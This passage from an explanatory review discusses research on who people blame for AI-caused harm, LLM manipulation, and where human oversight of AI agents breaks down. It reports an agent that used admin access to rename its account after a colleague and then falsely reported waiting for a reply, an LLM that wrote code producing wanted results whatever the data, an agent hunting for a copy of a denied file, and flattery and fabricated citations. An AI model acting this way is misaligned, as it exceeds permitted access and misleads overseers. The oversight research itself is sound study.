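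When Henry ordered the hacking, participants' blame ratings averaged 87 for him and 47 for the AI system. When he asked only for money and left the method to the system, the averages were 50 for him and 74 for the system. They were almost the same when the system also chose the goal (49 and 73). Participants evidently cared whether the system had chosen to commit the crime, but whether it had also chosen the goal made no measurable difference.

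Henry is a "malicious user" in the first version and an innocent one in the second, so his intentions changed along with the system's autonomy. That change in intentions is enough to explain why people blamed him less. The increase in blame for the system is better evidence that autonomy matters. It is harder to explain why Henry still received an average blame rating of 49 for talking about his plans. The ratings varied widely, so this average combines people who blamed him heavily with others who hardly blamed him.

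In the basic story, participants read that the system "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously." The experiments therefore show how people assign blame after being told that an AI system made a choice, but not whether they would have reached that conclusion themselves.

### The same act by a human and by an AI system

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI system gave the instruction and Henry carried it out. Comparing the results with the second experiment shows how much blame a human and an AI system each get for doing the same thing.

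| What they did | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank because the other said to | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Told the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank to make money | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more in every row. The two columns come from different groups of participants, and the stories weren't perfectly matched (one reversed version called the AI system "rogue"), but these are unlikely to be the only reasons for such large differences.

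The researchers suggest that people think of an AI system as less free to refuse than a person. A man who hacks a bank because he was told to could have said no, so people assume he wanted to do it. They may assume an AI system just does what its user says. This would explain why the gap is largest when the hacker followed orders and smallest when the hacker chose the crime.

Results from other settings are mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than humans, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. They also cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

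### Adding the developer

The fourth experiment added the company that made the AI system. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the developer had not done adequate safety tests, and experts said it could have anticipated the problem if it had. Henry had also left the system running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it continuously. Participants' blame ratings were 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI system and 36 for Henry.

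In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered during testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Henry's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI system's at 49. They blamed the developer about as much when it had failed to do the tests as when it had ignored a warning, so skipping the tests would not have protected a company from their criticism.

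The claim that people blame the machine holds only for stories in which no human had clearly done anything wrong. When a person ordered the crime or the company developing the AI system neglected the tests, participants blamed that person or company more than the system. They also blamed the system less than they blamed a human for the same conduct.

Some philosophers and lawyers worry about a "responsibility gap," in which nobody is responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. Carro and Lagnado consider their results evidence against such a gap. The results show that people are still willing to blame humans, but the worry is also about whether that blame would be fair, which a survey can't determine.

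The researchers also conclude that mentioning the developer reduces blame on the user but not on the AI system, though this is less certain. Compared with the second experiment, blame for the harmless request fell from 50 to 36 for Henry and from 74 to 68 for the system. Only the drop for Henry was statistically significant, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two drops. Only the earlier story mentioned Henry's political campaign, so the developer wasn't the only difference between the stories.

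In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI system as two parts, an LLM that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The blame Henry received for the harmless request fell to 28, although he had made the same request as before. How much people blame someone therefore seems to depend partly on what else the story mentions.

### Whom users hold responsible for manipulation

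*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined a less dramatic kind of harm through interviews with 34 people about eleven scenarios in which an LLM manipulated or deceived someone, for example by recommending products nobody had asked about. Participants compared each manipulative reply with a neutral one and said who they held responsible.

In one scenario, the LLM's replies falsely described it as a licensed mental health counselor. Twenty-two participants blamed the company, eight blamed the LLM, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody. In another, the LLM's answer cited academic references that were probably fabricated. Thirteen participants blamed the LLM, 11 blamed the company and two blamed the user. When the LLM flattered someone excessively, six participants blamed the user, and one of them said users "just blindly trust" it.

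Earlier research on manipulative websites found that users overwhelmingly blame the company. Somebody must have decided to hide an "unsubscribe" button, but an LLM may flatter people without anyone having planned it, so users have to guess whether the flattery was deliberate. Shi and colleagues found that people who thought the manipulation was deceptive often blamed deliberate design choices. Those who missed it or considered it normal were more likely to blame the LLM or the user.

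The researchers' examples don't fully support their claim that some participants treated the LLM as an independent actor. One participant said that the model "might have bias," and another that it was the LLM's nature to respond to input. People can say similar things about a car that pulls to the left. They may blame a machine because they think the fault is inside it, without thinking that it chose to do wrong or should answer for it. This could also explain the high blame ratings in Carro and Lagnado's experiments.

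Disclaimers also confused some people about responsibility. One participant thought a warning about possible errors put the company in "a grey area." The study was small, most of its participants were young, and it didn't compare scenarios with and without a disclaimer, so it can't show how much a disclaimer protects a company from blame.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

People may also blame a human who had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. It introduced the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen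 by accident or on purpose.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to prepare 500 payments an hour and requires an employee to approve each one, which gives her about seven seconds per payment. If one goes to a fraudster, the bank can truthfully say that she approved it, even though nobody could have checked it properly in that time.

The developer in Carro and Lagnado's story had a similar defense, since it expected users to supervise the system continuously. Participants didn't accept it, and blamed Henry less than half as much as they blamed the developer. But they had read that the developer should have done more tests. News reports about a real accident may identify the operator long before anyone finds out how the company tested its product. Henry was also an ordinary customer, and people might have blamed an employee more if their job was to watch the system.

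People can also make this mistake when they refuse to see a system as an agent. If they think of an AI system as a simple tool, like a hammer, they may assume its user controlled what it did. They could then blame the bank employee for a payment that the system chose and that she had seven seconds to stop.

### Whether calling software an agent protects companies

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that humanlike language can hide who is responsible. Saying "the AI made a decision" makes the system sound accountable for the result, although people chose its training data, its objective and how to use its output. When a bank turns down everyone who scores below 600, the bank has made that decision, even if a network calculated the scores.

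The commentary is mainly about laws and government contracts. It recommends verbs such as "classify," "score" and "rank" for what a system does, and keeping "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effects. A contract should name the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it uses, rather than just stating that "AI verifies identity." Then an agency knows whom to contact when the program fails and has a standard for judging it.

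This is good advice for a contract whether or not humanlike language misleads the public. The evidence that it does is weak. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment read that the AI system had decided to hack the bank, and still blamed the developer more. The researchers didn't vary the wording, but Hou and colleagues did, and mostly found no effect on people's opinions about AI. Neither experiment tested how wording affects a judge interpreting a law.

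Words like "score" and "rank" describe what SmartCredit does well, but they don't cover everything an AI agent does. Suppose a manager denies an agent access to a file, and it looks for a copy elsewhere. If she reads in the incident report that the agent "tried another way to get the file," she will know to protect the copies too. "Generated a further sequence of commands" would also be true, but it would give her less idea what to expect.

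An accurate description of this kind can make a company more accountable. If its own tests show that its software looks for ways around restrictions, the company can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the developer 81 for foreseeability when its tests had revealed the danger, compared with 62 when it hadn't tested enough.

Brookings acknowledges that "agent" began as a technical term for a system that selects actions to do well on some measure, but objects to using the word in ways that suggest human thought or more independence than developers have given the system. It also states that AI systems have no intentions or understanding. Philosophers still dispute that claim, but Brookings's argument about accountability doesn't depend on it. A dog can want to bite someone, and we can still hold the owner responsible for letting it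 off the leash. Similarly, a writer can report both that an agent looked for a way around a restriction and that the company gave it access to the bank's accounts.

### Forgiving a machine's errors

Holtzman and Nimrod, in *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction*, define forgiving a machine as a change from negative to positive feelings that keeps a user from abandoning it after an error. Some researchers think this is easier for people who see the machine as a social actor. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, propose that such users treat an error as a misstep that could happen to anyone, so they don't have to change their minds about how reliable the machine is.

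The last step doesn't follow from the others. You can forgive a friend for always being late and still tell her that dinner is at seven when it is at seven thirty. Forgiving her changes how you feel about her, but you still expect her to be late. Users could likewise stop being angry with an LLM and still check its work.

Viana and colleagues base this proposal on earlier research. They also cite studies suggesting that an LLM's flattery makes people trust it more, and that people value a product more after putting effort into it. Their own data come from hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used LLMs. Forgiveness was not a category in their analysis.

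The students' accounts don't fit the proposal very well. Thirty-five mentioned made-up answers, and 31 said they checked the LLM's output against other sources. Twenty-five had lost trust in LLMs to some extent. One student began using LLMs only as a last resort after discovering that an LLM had written a function that produced the results the student wanted, whatever the data. Another stopped using LLMs to find research papers because so many of the papers didn't exist. These students had changed their beliefs about how reliable LLMs were, at least for particular tasks.

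Some participants also treated the LLM as a social actor. One called it "he," thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it, but also said it couldn't be trusted because it was "just a mathematical framework" that produced words based on probabilities. Twenty of the 36 participants switched between these two ways of talking. The researchers think switching helps people tolerate the frustration of correcting an LLM, which is plausible, but it doesn't mean that people forget the LLM's mistakes.

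People can also excuse errors without thinking of the system as a person. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people how they would react to different errors by a chatbot. They called a factual error minor in 18% of reactions and blamed a human, for example for asking an unclear question, in 12%. They called a biased answer minor in 40% of reactions. A user who blames her own question has no reason to doubt the chatbot, and may wrongly trust it again.

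The explanation people give for an error may therefore matter more than whether they forgive it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), one student attributed a grading mistake to the limits of an AI tutor's memory, while another attributed one to ordinary human fallibility. If the first student is right, she can expect more mistakes in long conversations than in short ones. These are only two students, and the researchers found little evidence that believing a tutor was human or AI changed how reliable students considered its feedback. Researchers could test the proposal about forgiveness by showing two groups the same errors, describing the system in human terms to only one group, and asking both to predict how often it will be wrong.

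### Distrusting a system and using it anyway

Many of the students in Viana and colleagues' interviews distrusted LLMs but continued to use them. This needn't be irrational. Suppose a programmer can do a task herself in 60 minutes. Asking an LLM takes 5 minutes and checking its answer takes 10. She thinks it has a 40% chance of being wrong, in which case she will have to do the task herself. On average, using the LLM will take her

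5 + 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes.

She should use it even though she doesn't trust it much. If checking took 40 minutes, the average would be 69 minutes and she would do better without the LLM. She trusts it equally in both cases, but it is worth using only when its work is easy to check. (This assumes that she catches every error.)

The students made similar calculations. Thirty-three justified using LLMs for certain kinds of tasks, usually tedious ones where errors did little harm. One student had spent two hours trying to get an LLM to rearrange some data, then learned to do it in thirty minutes from documentation and videos. Twenty-two students had given up on LLMs for some tasks because they were too much trouble.

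Viana and colleagues emphasize the pressure on students to use LLMs and call it coercion, which seems too strong a word for most of the students. Seventeen mentioned the demands of their institution, and one student said that in a competitive market, "if you're not doing it, somebody else is." But 29 justified using LLMs on the grounds of efficiency, and one managed without them entirely.

Continued use also differs from reliance. The programmer who checks every answer uses the LLM often but relies only on the answers that pass her check, while someone who uses it once a month might accept whatever it writes. Researchers can't tell from interviews how often the students accepted a wrong answer, and people may say they check more carefully than they do. To measure reliance, researchers have to give people answers known to be right or wrong and record which ones they accept. Chen and colleagues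 did this and found that describing an LLM as a companion made people see more of a mind in it but didn't make them rely on it more.

People sometimes want an answer they don't believe. One participant in Shi and colleagues' study preferred an LLM's flattering estimate of a user's IQ, although she "didn't entirely believe" it, because she wanted a definite number. Participants recognized manipulation in 310 of the 374 replies they judged, but in 57 of those cases they still preferred the manipulative reply to the neutral one. Recognizing that an LLM is trying to please them, or that a company has trained it to, evidently doesn't always make people want it to stop.

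## Where human oversight of AI agents breaks down

Someone can distrust an AI agent, check its work and still approve a serious error. She may lack the information that would reveal the error, or have it and not look at it. She may also look at it and misunderstand it, or understand it too late to act.

### From an error to a correction

Human oversight is a popular safeguard, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for it in high-risk AI systems, but its proponents often don't specify what the overseer should do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with a framework that grew out of a 2025 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone must be assigned to do it, and they consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, an approval step that never prevents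 or lessens harm is ineffective, however carefully staff carry it out.

Monitoring succeeds if the overseer has the right information, notices the relevant part of it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds if she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if some available action would solve the problem. For a single error, this amounts to four steps. The error must be detectable, the person must look in the right place, she must recognize the error, and her intervention must work. Gaube and colleagues give no formula, but the chance of averting the harm is the product of the chances of these steps:

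P(harm averted) = P(D) × P(L | D) × P(R | D, L) × P(I | D, L, R)

D means the error is detectable, L that the person looks, R that she recognizes the error, and I that the intervention works. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability covers only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded.

Take the bank employee who has seven seconds to approve each payment. Suppose that 80% of payments to fraudsters show an unfamiliar account number on her screen. She looks at the account number half of the time, recognizes 75% of the unfamiliar ones she looks at, and stops 90% of those payments before the money leaves. She prevents

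0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.27,

or 27% of the losses. A stop button that never failed would raise this only to 30%. Looking at the account number every time would double it to 54%, provided that she still recognized as many of the bad ones. She might not, because she would have less time for each. Even if all four steps worked 90% of the time, she would prevent only about 66% of the losses.

The formula covers one person with one chance to catch the error. A second reviewer adds another chance, but may miss the same things or assume the first has already checked. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that appointing two official overseers could leave neither feeling responsible.

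Oversight can also have aims other than catching errors. A less demanding aim is for the person to take over when the system reaches the limit of its abilities. The most demanding is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone, which requires the person to fix wrong outputs without changing correct ones.

### Errors that leave little to see

The person whose job is to catch an AI system's errors can't always detect them. A loan officer who reviews SmartCredit's scores one at a time can't tell that the network scores one group lower than another with the same repayment record, because the difference appears only when someone compares thousands of scores. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, while developers study results over weeks and retrain the system if necessary.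 A compliance officer might make sure it meets legal requirements.

AI agents add another difficulty because they act as well as produce output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. To find out whether an agent opened a file of passwords, a reviewer has to check its permission requests or action log separately from the code.

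Logs often contain evidence of an agent's error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, none of the agents acted on it. Errors typically entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later.

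In one log, an AI agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It was logged in to the company's chat program as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who saw only these reports would have thought that Alex was slow to answer. The renaming was in the log, but she would have had to read back to find it.

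These results show that errors are often detectable in principle, but not that people would detect them. The LLM that annotated the 95 runs knew that each had failed, whereas someone supervising an agent doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

### Why reliable systems make people poor monitors

Psychologists and engineers studied how people supervise machines long before LLMs existed. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983), summarized in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), describes what happens when a machine takes over routine work. The person who used to do the work becomes a supervisor who steps in when the machine fails, but she no longer gets the experience she needs to do that effectively. An operator who hasn't run a process by hand for a year may have to take over when it is behaving most strangely.

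Later research found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable, which researchers call complacency. They also described automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for information oneself. A radiologist shows automation bias if an AI system marks a scan as clear and she therefore doesn't search it properly. Either complacency or automation bias can lead her to miss a tumor, but with automation bias she may still be paying close attention to the screen.

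Reliability has this effect partly because it leaves the supervisor with little to correct. Suppose a supervisor checks 100 outputs a day. If one output in 50 is wrong, she will see about two errors a day. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see one every two working weeks and spend the rest of her time checking correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Employers can make this worse by setting productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

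Checking a system less can be reasonable if it is rarely wrong and its errors do little harm, because most checks will find nothing. But someone who checks less will also notice fewer errors. Because she judges the system's reliability by the errors she notices, it will then seem to need even less checking.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another felt that their programming skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything. Some participants deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others realized only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for instance when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

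*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found signs of the same process in records of real work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate for it rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

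The paper attributes the change to habit and a growing workload. It rules out the other explanations that the proposed changes got smaller and that approval rose over time for everyone. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, in which case the code would have deserved more approval. Determining whether oversight got worse would require knowing how much of the approved code was defective.

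### Six small programs and their hidden mistakes

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the errors in their experiment, so they could count the ones that were missed. They analyzed data from 36 people aged 19 to 35 who could program in Python, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate. Each participant used an AI agent to write six short programs, such as one that calculated how much each member of a club owed. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They had to run a set of automatic checks and could submit each program only after it passed.

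The agent's code was correct for two of the six tasks. For another two, it had a visible failure, so the checks failed and a comment revealed the problem. For the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied enormously by task.

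| What the program did | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merged overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Listed who attended each class | Dropped people from their other classes | 3 of 12 |
| Reported the status of machines | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
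| Combined duplicate labels | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Added up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

With about 12 people per task, one or two more successes would change any of these rates noticeably. But the range from 1 to 9 is wide enough that the overall figure of 39% must depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of the share of errors programmers catch in general.

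Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom used them. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since catching the errors seems to have depended more on knowing how to program than on practice at delegating programming to agents.

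The researchers also traced how far participants got with each silent defect, using the messages they sent, the examples they ran and the code changes they made.

| What the participant did | Number of defects | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on a program with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
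| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

*Participants fixed another two defects without a check aimed at a specific risk.*

Nearly everyone checked something, so laziness is a poor explanation for the result. Oversight failed most often, by far, when participants had to decide what to check. In 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code. Neither these checks nor a sensible test of cancelled charges would necessarily reveal that the billing program ignored refunds. A participant could reveal this by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member, who should then owe nothing.

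One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, so they tested this themselves, and the program failed. Others relied on the agent to find such problems. One told it to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Using an agent's tests can be reasonable, but if the agent left refunds out of the program, it may also leave them out of the tests.

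Every defect was detectable, but participants obtained evidence that revealed it in only about half of the cases. Five times, they produced output that revealed the defect but didn't realize what it meant, and four times they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. These later steps went fairly well, so a better way of correcting the code would have made little difference.

### Feeling careful and being careful

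Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three things people may mean by oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she has checked the agent's work. Behavioral oversight is what she visibly does to check it, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether she finds the defect and fixes it. A company that asks staff whether they reviewed an agent's work measures perceived oversight, and one that records how many tests they ran measures behavioral oversight, but neither method measures how many errors got through.

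Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 34 (79%) of the 43 programs that still had a silent defect. They were about as confident on the task that one in 12 got right as on the one that a quarter got right. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, but this did not significantly change their confidence.

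This resembles the overconfidence of the Aalto students who used ChatGPT, but a participant here could have had a specific reason for her confidence. The program had passed its checks and every example she had tried, and the screen showed no sign of a problem. She overestimated how strong this evidence was.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they had caught the silent defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, the average difference was 0.93 points. But people who generally rated themselves high weren't necessarily more thorough than people who rated themselves low. A manager could therefore learn something from an employee saying that she checked a report less carefully than usual, but not much from comparing two employees' ratings.

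Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the programs whose silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of this difference is a result of success, because anyone who finds an error also has to fix it and test the program again, but taking longer may also help people find errors. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), and part of that difference is a result of success too. They may have been reading and thinking during that time, which a record of keystrokes would not show.

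The researchers also looked for physical signs of attention, using glasses that tracked participants' eyes and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. None of these measurements reliably distinguished people who caught a defect from those who missed it, so an employer could not use them to tell whether someone was really checking.

### What a visible failure changes

A visible failure gives people a reason to investigate. The checks in the experiment also stopped participants from submitting a program that had failed, so they couldn't overlook the problem as they could a silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues wanted to know whether a visible failure would also make people more careful on later tasks.

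Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert, and that one success was enough to restore their trust.

This possibility is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. The higher figure comes from only 12 people and the lower one from six, and each person's two attempts are not independent. Different tasks also appeared in different positions, though the gap between the two figures remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Overall, participants resolved about four in ten silent defects, whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. If alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%. The low figure may therefore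 have more to do with those six people than with the correct task in between.

Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check the code, but more of their checks were relevant to the task, and they were better at recognizing the defects those checks exposed. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect "a trap in the questions." Practice or suspicion could explain the improvement. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get a list of the errors they have just missed, and they have less reason to suspect planted errors.

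The experiment could also have made people less careful than they are in ordinary work, because nothing depended on the programs. One participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks seemed unimportant. But each program was a single function that people could read in minutes, while a real agent may change dozens of files at once.

### How developers oversee agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the results may reflect the company's habits and generous budgets.

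The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and broke a large task into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned not to "go completely hands-off" because the agent would make an important technical decision, forget it, and later make a different one. The developers discussed reviewing the finished work more than any other form of oversight.

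The developers rarely watched an agent work, since the tasks they assigned were often small and finished quickly. Intervening partway through was also difficult. One developer found that correcting an agent in the middle of a task didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. In terms of the four steps, the developers could recognize that something was wrong and still lack a good way to intervene.

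Developers also found the finished code difficult to review, because there was a lot of it and it was harder to understand than code they had written themselves. If they asked the agent to fix one problem, it might change something else, so they felt they had to review everything again. Some still read every line, especially when the code would become part of a larger system that other people depended on. They might let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use later.

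To save time, the developers also used four shortcuts when reviewing:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work.

The second shortcut can also fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, every silent defect passed the tests, though good tests would have caught them. One developer argued that people should put all their effort into the tests and ignore the code, but then somebody must think of cases like refunds and back-to-back classes before the agent writes anything. Reading the plan has a similar weakness. An agent may write in its plan that it will ask Alex Turner, and then write in its summary that it did, even if it never asked.

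Trusting an agent in an unfamiliar area is the riskiest of these habits, because people stop checking where they are least likely to notice an error by accident. One developer released a feature in the programming language Go only a month after learning about the language. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit." Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. That helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents trained on similar text may well make the same ones.

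Dhanorkar and colleagues don't consider these shortcuts lazy, because they think agents will always produce more than people can fully review and people have to settle for oversight that is good enough. That seems to describe the developers' situation correctly. But the interviews can't show whether their oversight was good enough, because neither the developers nor the researchers knew how many errors the developers had missed.

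### How far agents go before a person steps in

Oversight also depends on how often a person can step in. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and analyzed answers about 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

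Teams deliberately kept agents' runs short. In interviews about 20 systems, they said they gave up some of an agent's abilities to make it more reliable. Sixteen of the systems followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Some agents could only read data, so an agent that investigated a fault would write a report and leave an engineer to make the change. An error in the report would do no harm until the engineer acted on it.

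A short run makes errors easier to trace, but the survey doesn't show what people did when they intervened. Someone who approves every fifth step without reading it counts as intervening by this measure. The survey also relied on developers' own descriptions and reached them mainly through the researchers' networks and events. It ran from July to October 2025, and the researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed.

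Records of use suggest that people give agents more freedom as they get used to them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

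Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee agents, but have switched from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and approving every action may add little if the person clicks without reading. But people can interrupt only for problems they notice. Some users also interrupted for reasons unrelated to errors, such as because the agent was slow or they wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often and still miss as many silent defects as before, or more.

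Anthropic's finding about interruptions does not necessarily contradict *Habituation at the Gate*, in which experienced reviewers commented less. Interrupting an agent and reviewing its finished code are different activities, so people could do more of one and less of the other. Anthropic's data come from its own products, and its own model classified much of the activity.

On Anthropic's service for software developers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks also have more places where an error can go unnoticed, so people may be least involved when the result is hardest to check afterwards.

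### What a reviewer sees in 1,000 outputs

An overseer can also object to work that is correct. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to distinguish signs of a real problem from everything else. How well she does depends on both how many errors she catches and how many false alarms she raises.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 2% of which are defective. She catches 39% of the defects, the same share as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. The 2% and 5% figures are hypothetical.

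| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Correct | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

About 12 defects get through. Of the 57 outputs she flags, only 8, or about 14%, are defective. She is much more likely to flag a defective output than a correct one, but most of her flags are false alarms because there are 49 times as many correct outputs.

From her own experience, she would probably conclude that she is too suspicious. If each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate, she will spend about 14 hours on them, 12 of them on outputs that were fine. She will hear about every false alarm, while the 12 defects she approved may stay hidden for months. If she responds by flagging only what looks clearly wrong, she might catch 20% of the defects and wrongly flag 1% of the correct outputs. Her flags would then be right about 29% of the time, twice as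 often as before, but 16 defects would get through instead of 12.

A more reliable system makes this worse for the reviewer, though it benefits everyone who depends on the outputs. If only 0.2% of outputs were defective and she went back to her earlier way of checking, then for every 1,000 outputs she would miss about one defect and still raise about 50 false alarms. Only one or two in every hundred flags would be right. Her colleagues might soon stop taking her flags seriously, including the valid one about the payroll program that mishandles February.

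## What makes human oversight more effective

A reviewer who lets defects through needs different help depending on where she goes wrong. If she adopts the AI system's answer before forming her own, showing her the answer later may help. This won't help if she forms her own view but checks the wrong things, because she then needs a better idea of what to check.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

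Cognitive forcing is a remedy for automation bias that makes people think about a case before they can accept an AI system's answer, usually by hiding the answer at first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three versions with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Depending on the version, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, ask to see it, or wait for it. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away, but they liked the most effective versions least.

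Forcing most helped people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, so it may do least for those who most readily accept an answer without thinking. However, in a study of explanations rather than forcing, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition when an AI system helped them judge loan applications.

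Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied cognitive forcing to the plans that AI systems write before doing a task. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

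People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered what-if questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that did no exercise. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so their opinions did not reliably indicate which exercise worked better.

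The group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate in the study's raw comparison but the least accurate in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Tasks with errors also appeared harder in the raw comparison but easier in the adjusted analysis, so one of the analyses may have scored the answers backwards.

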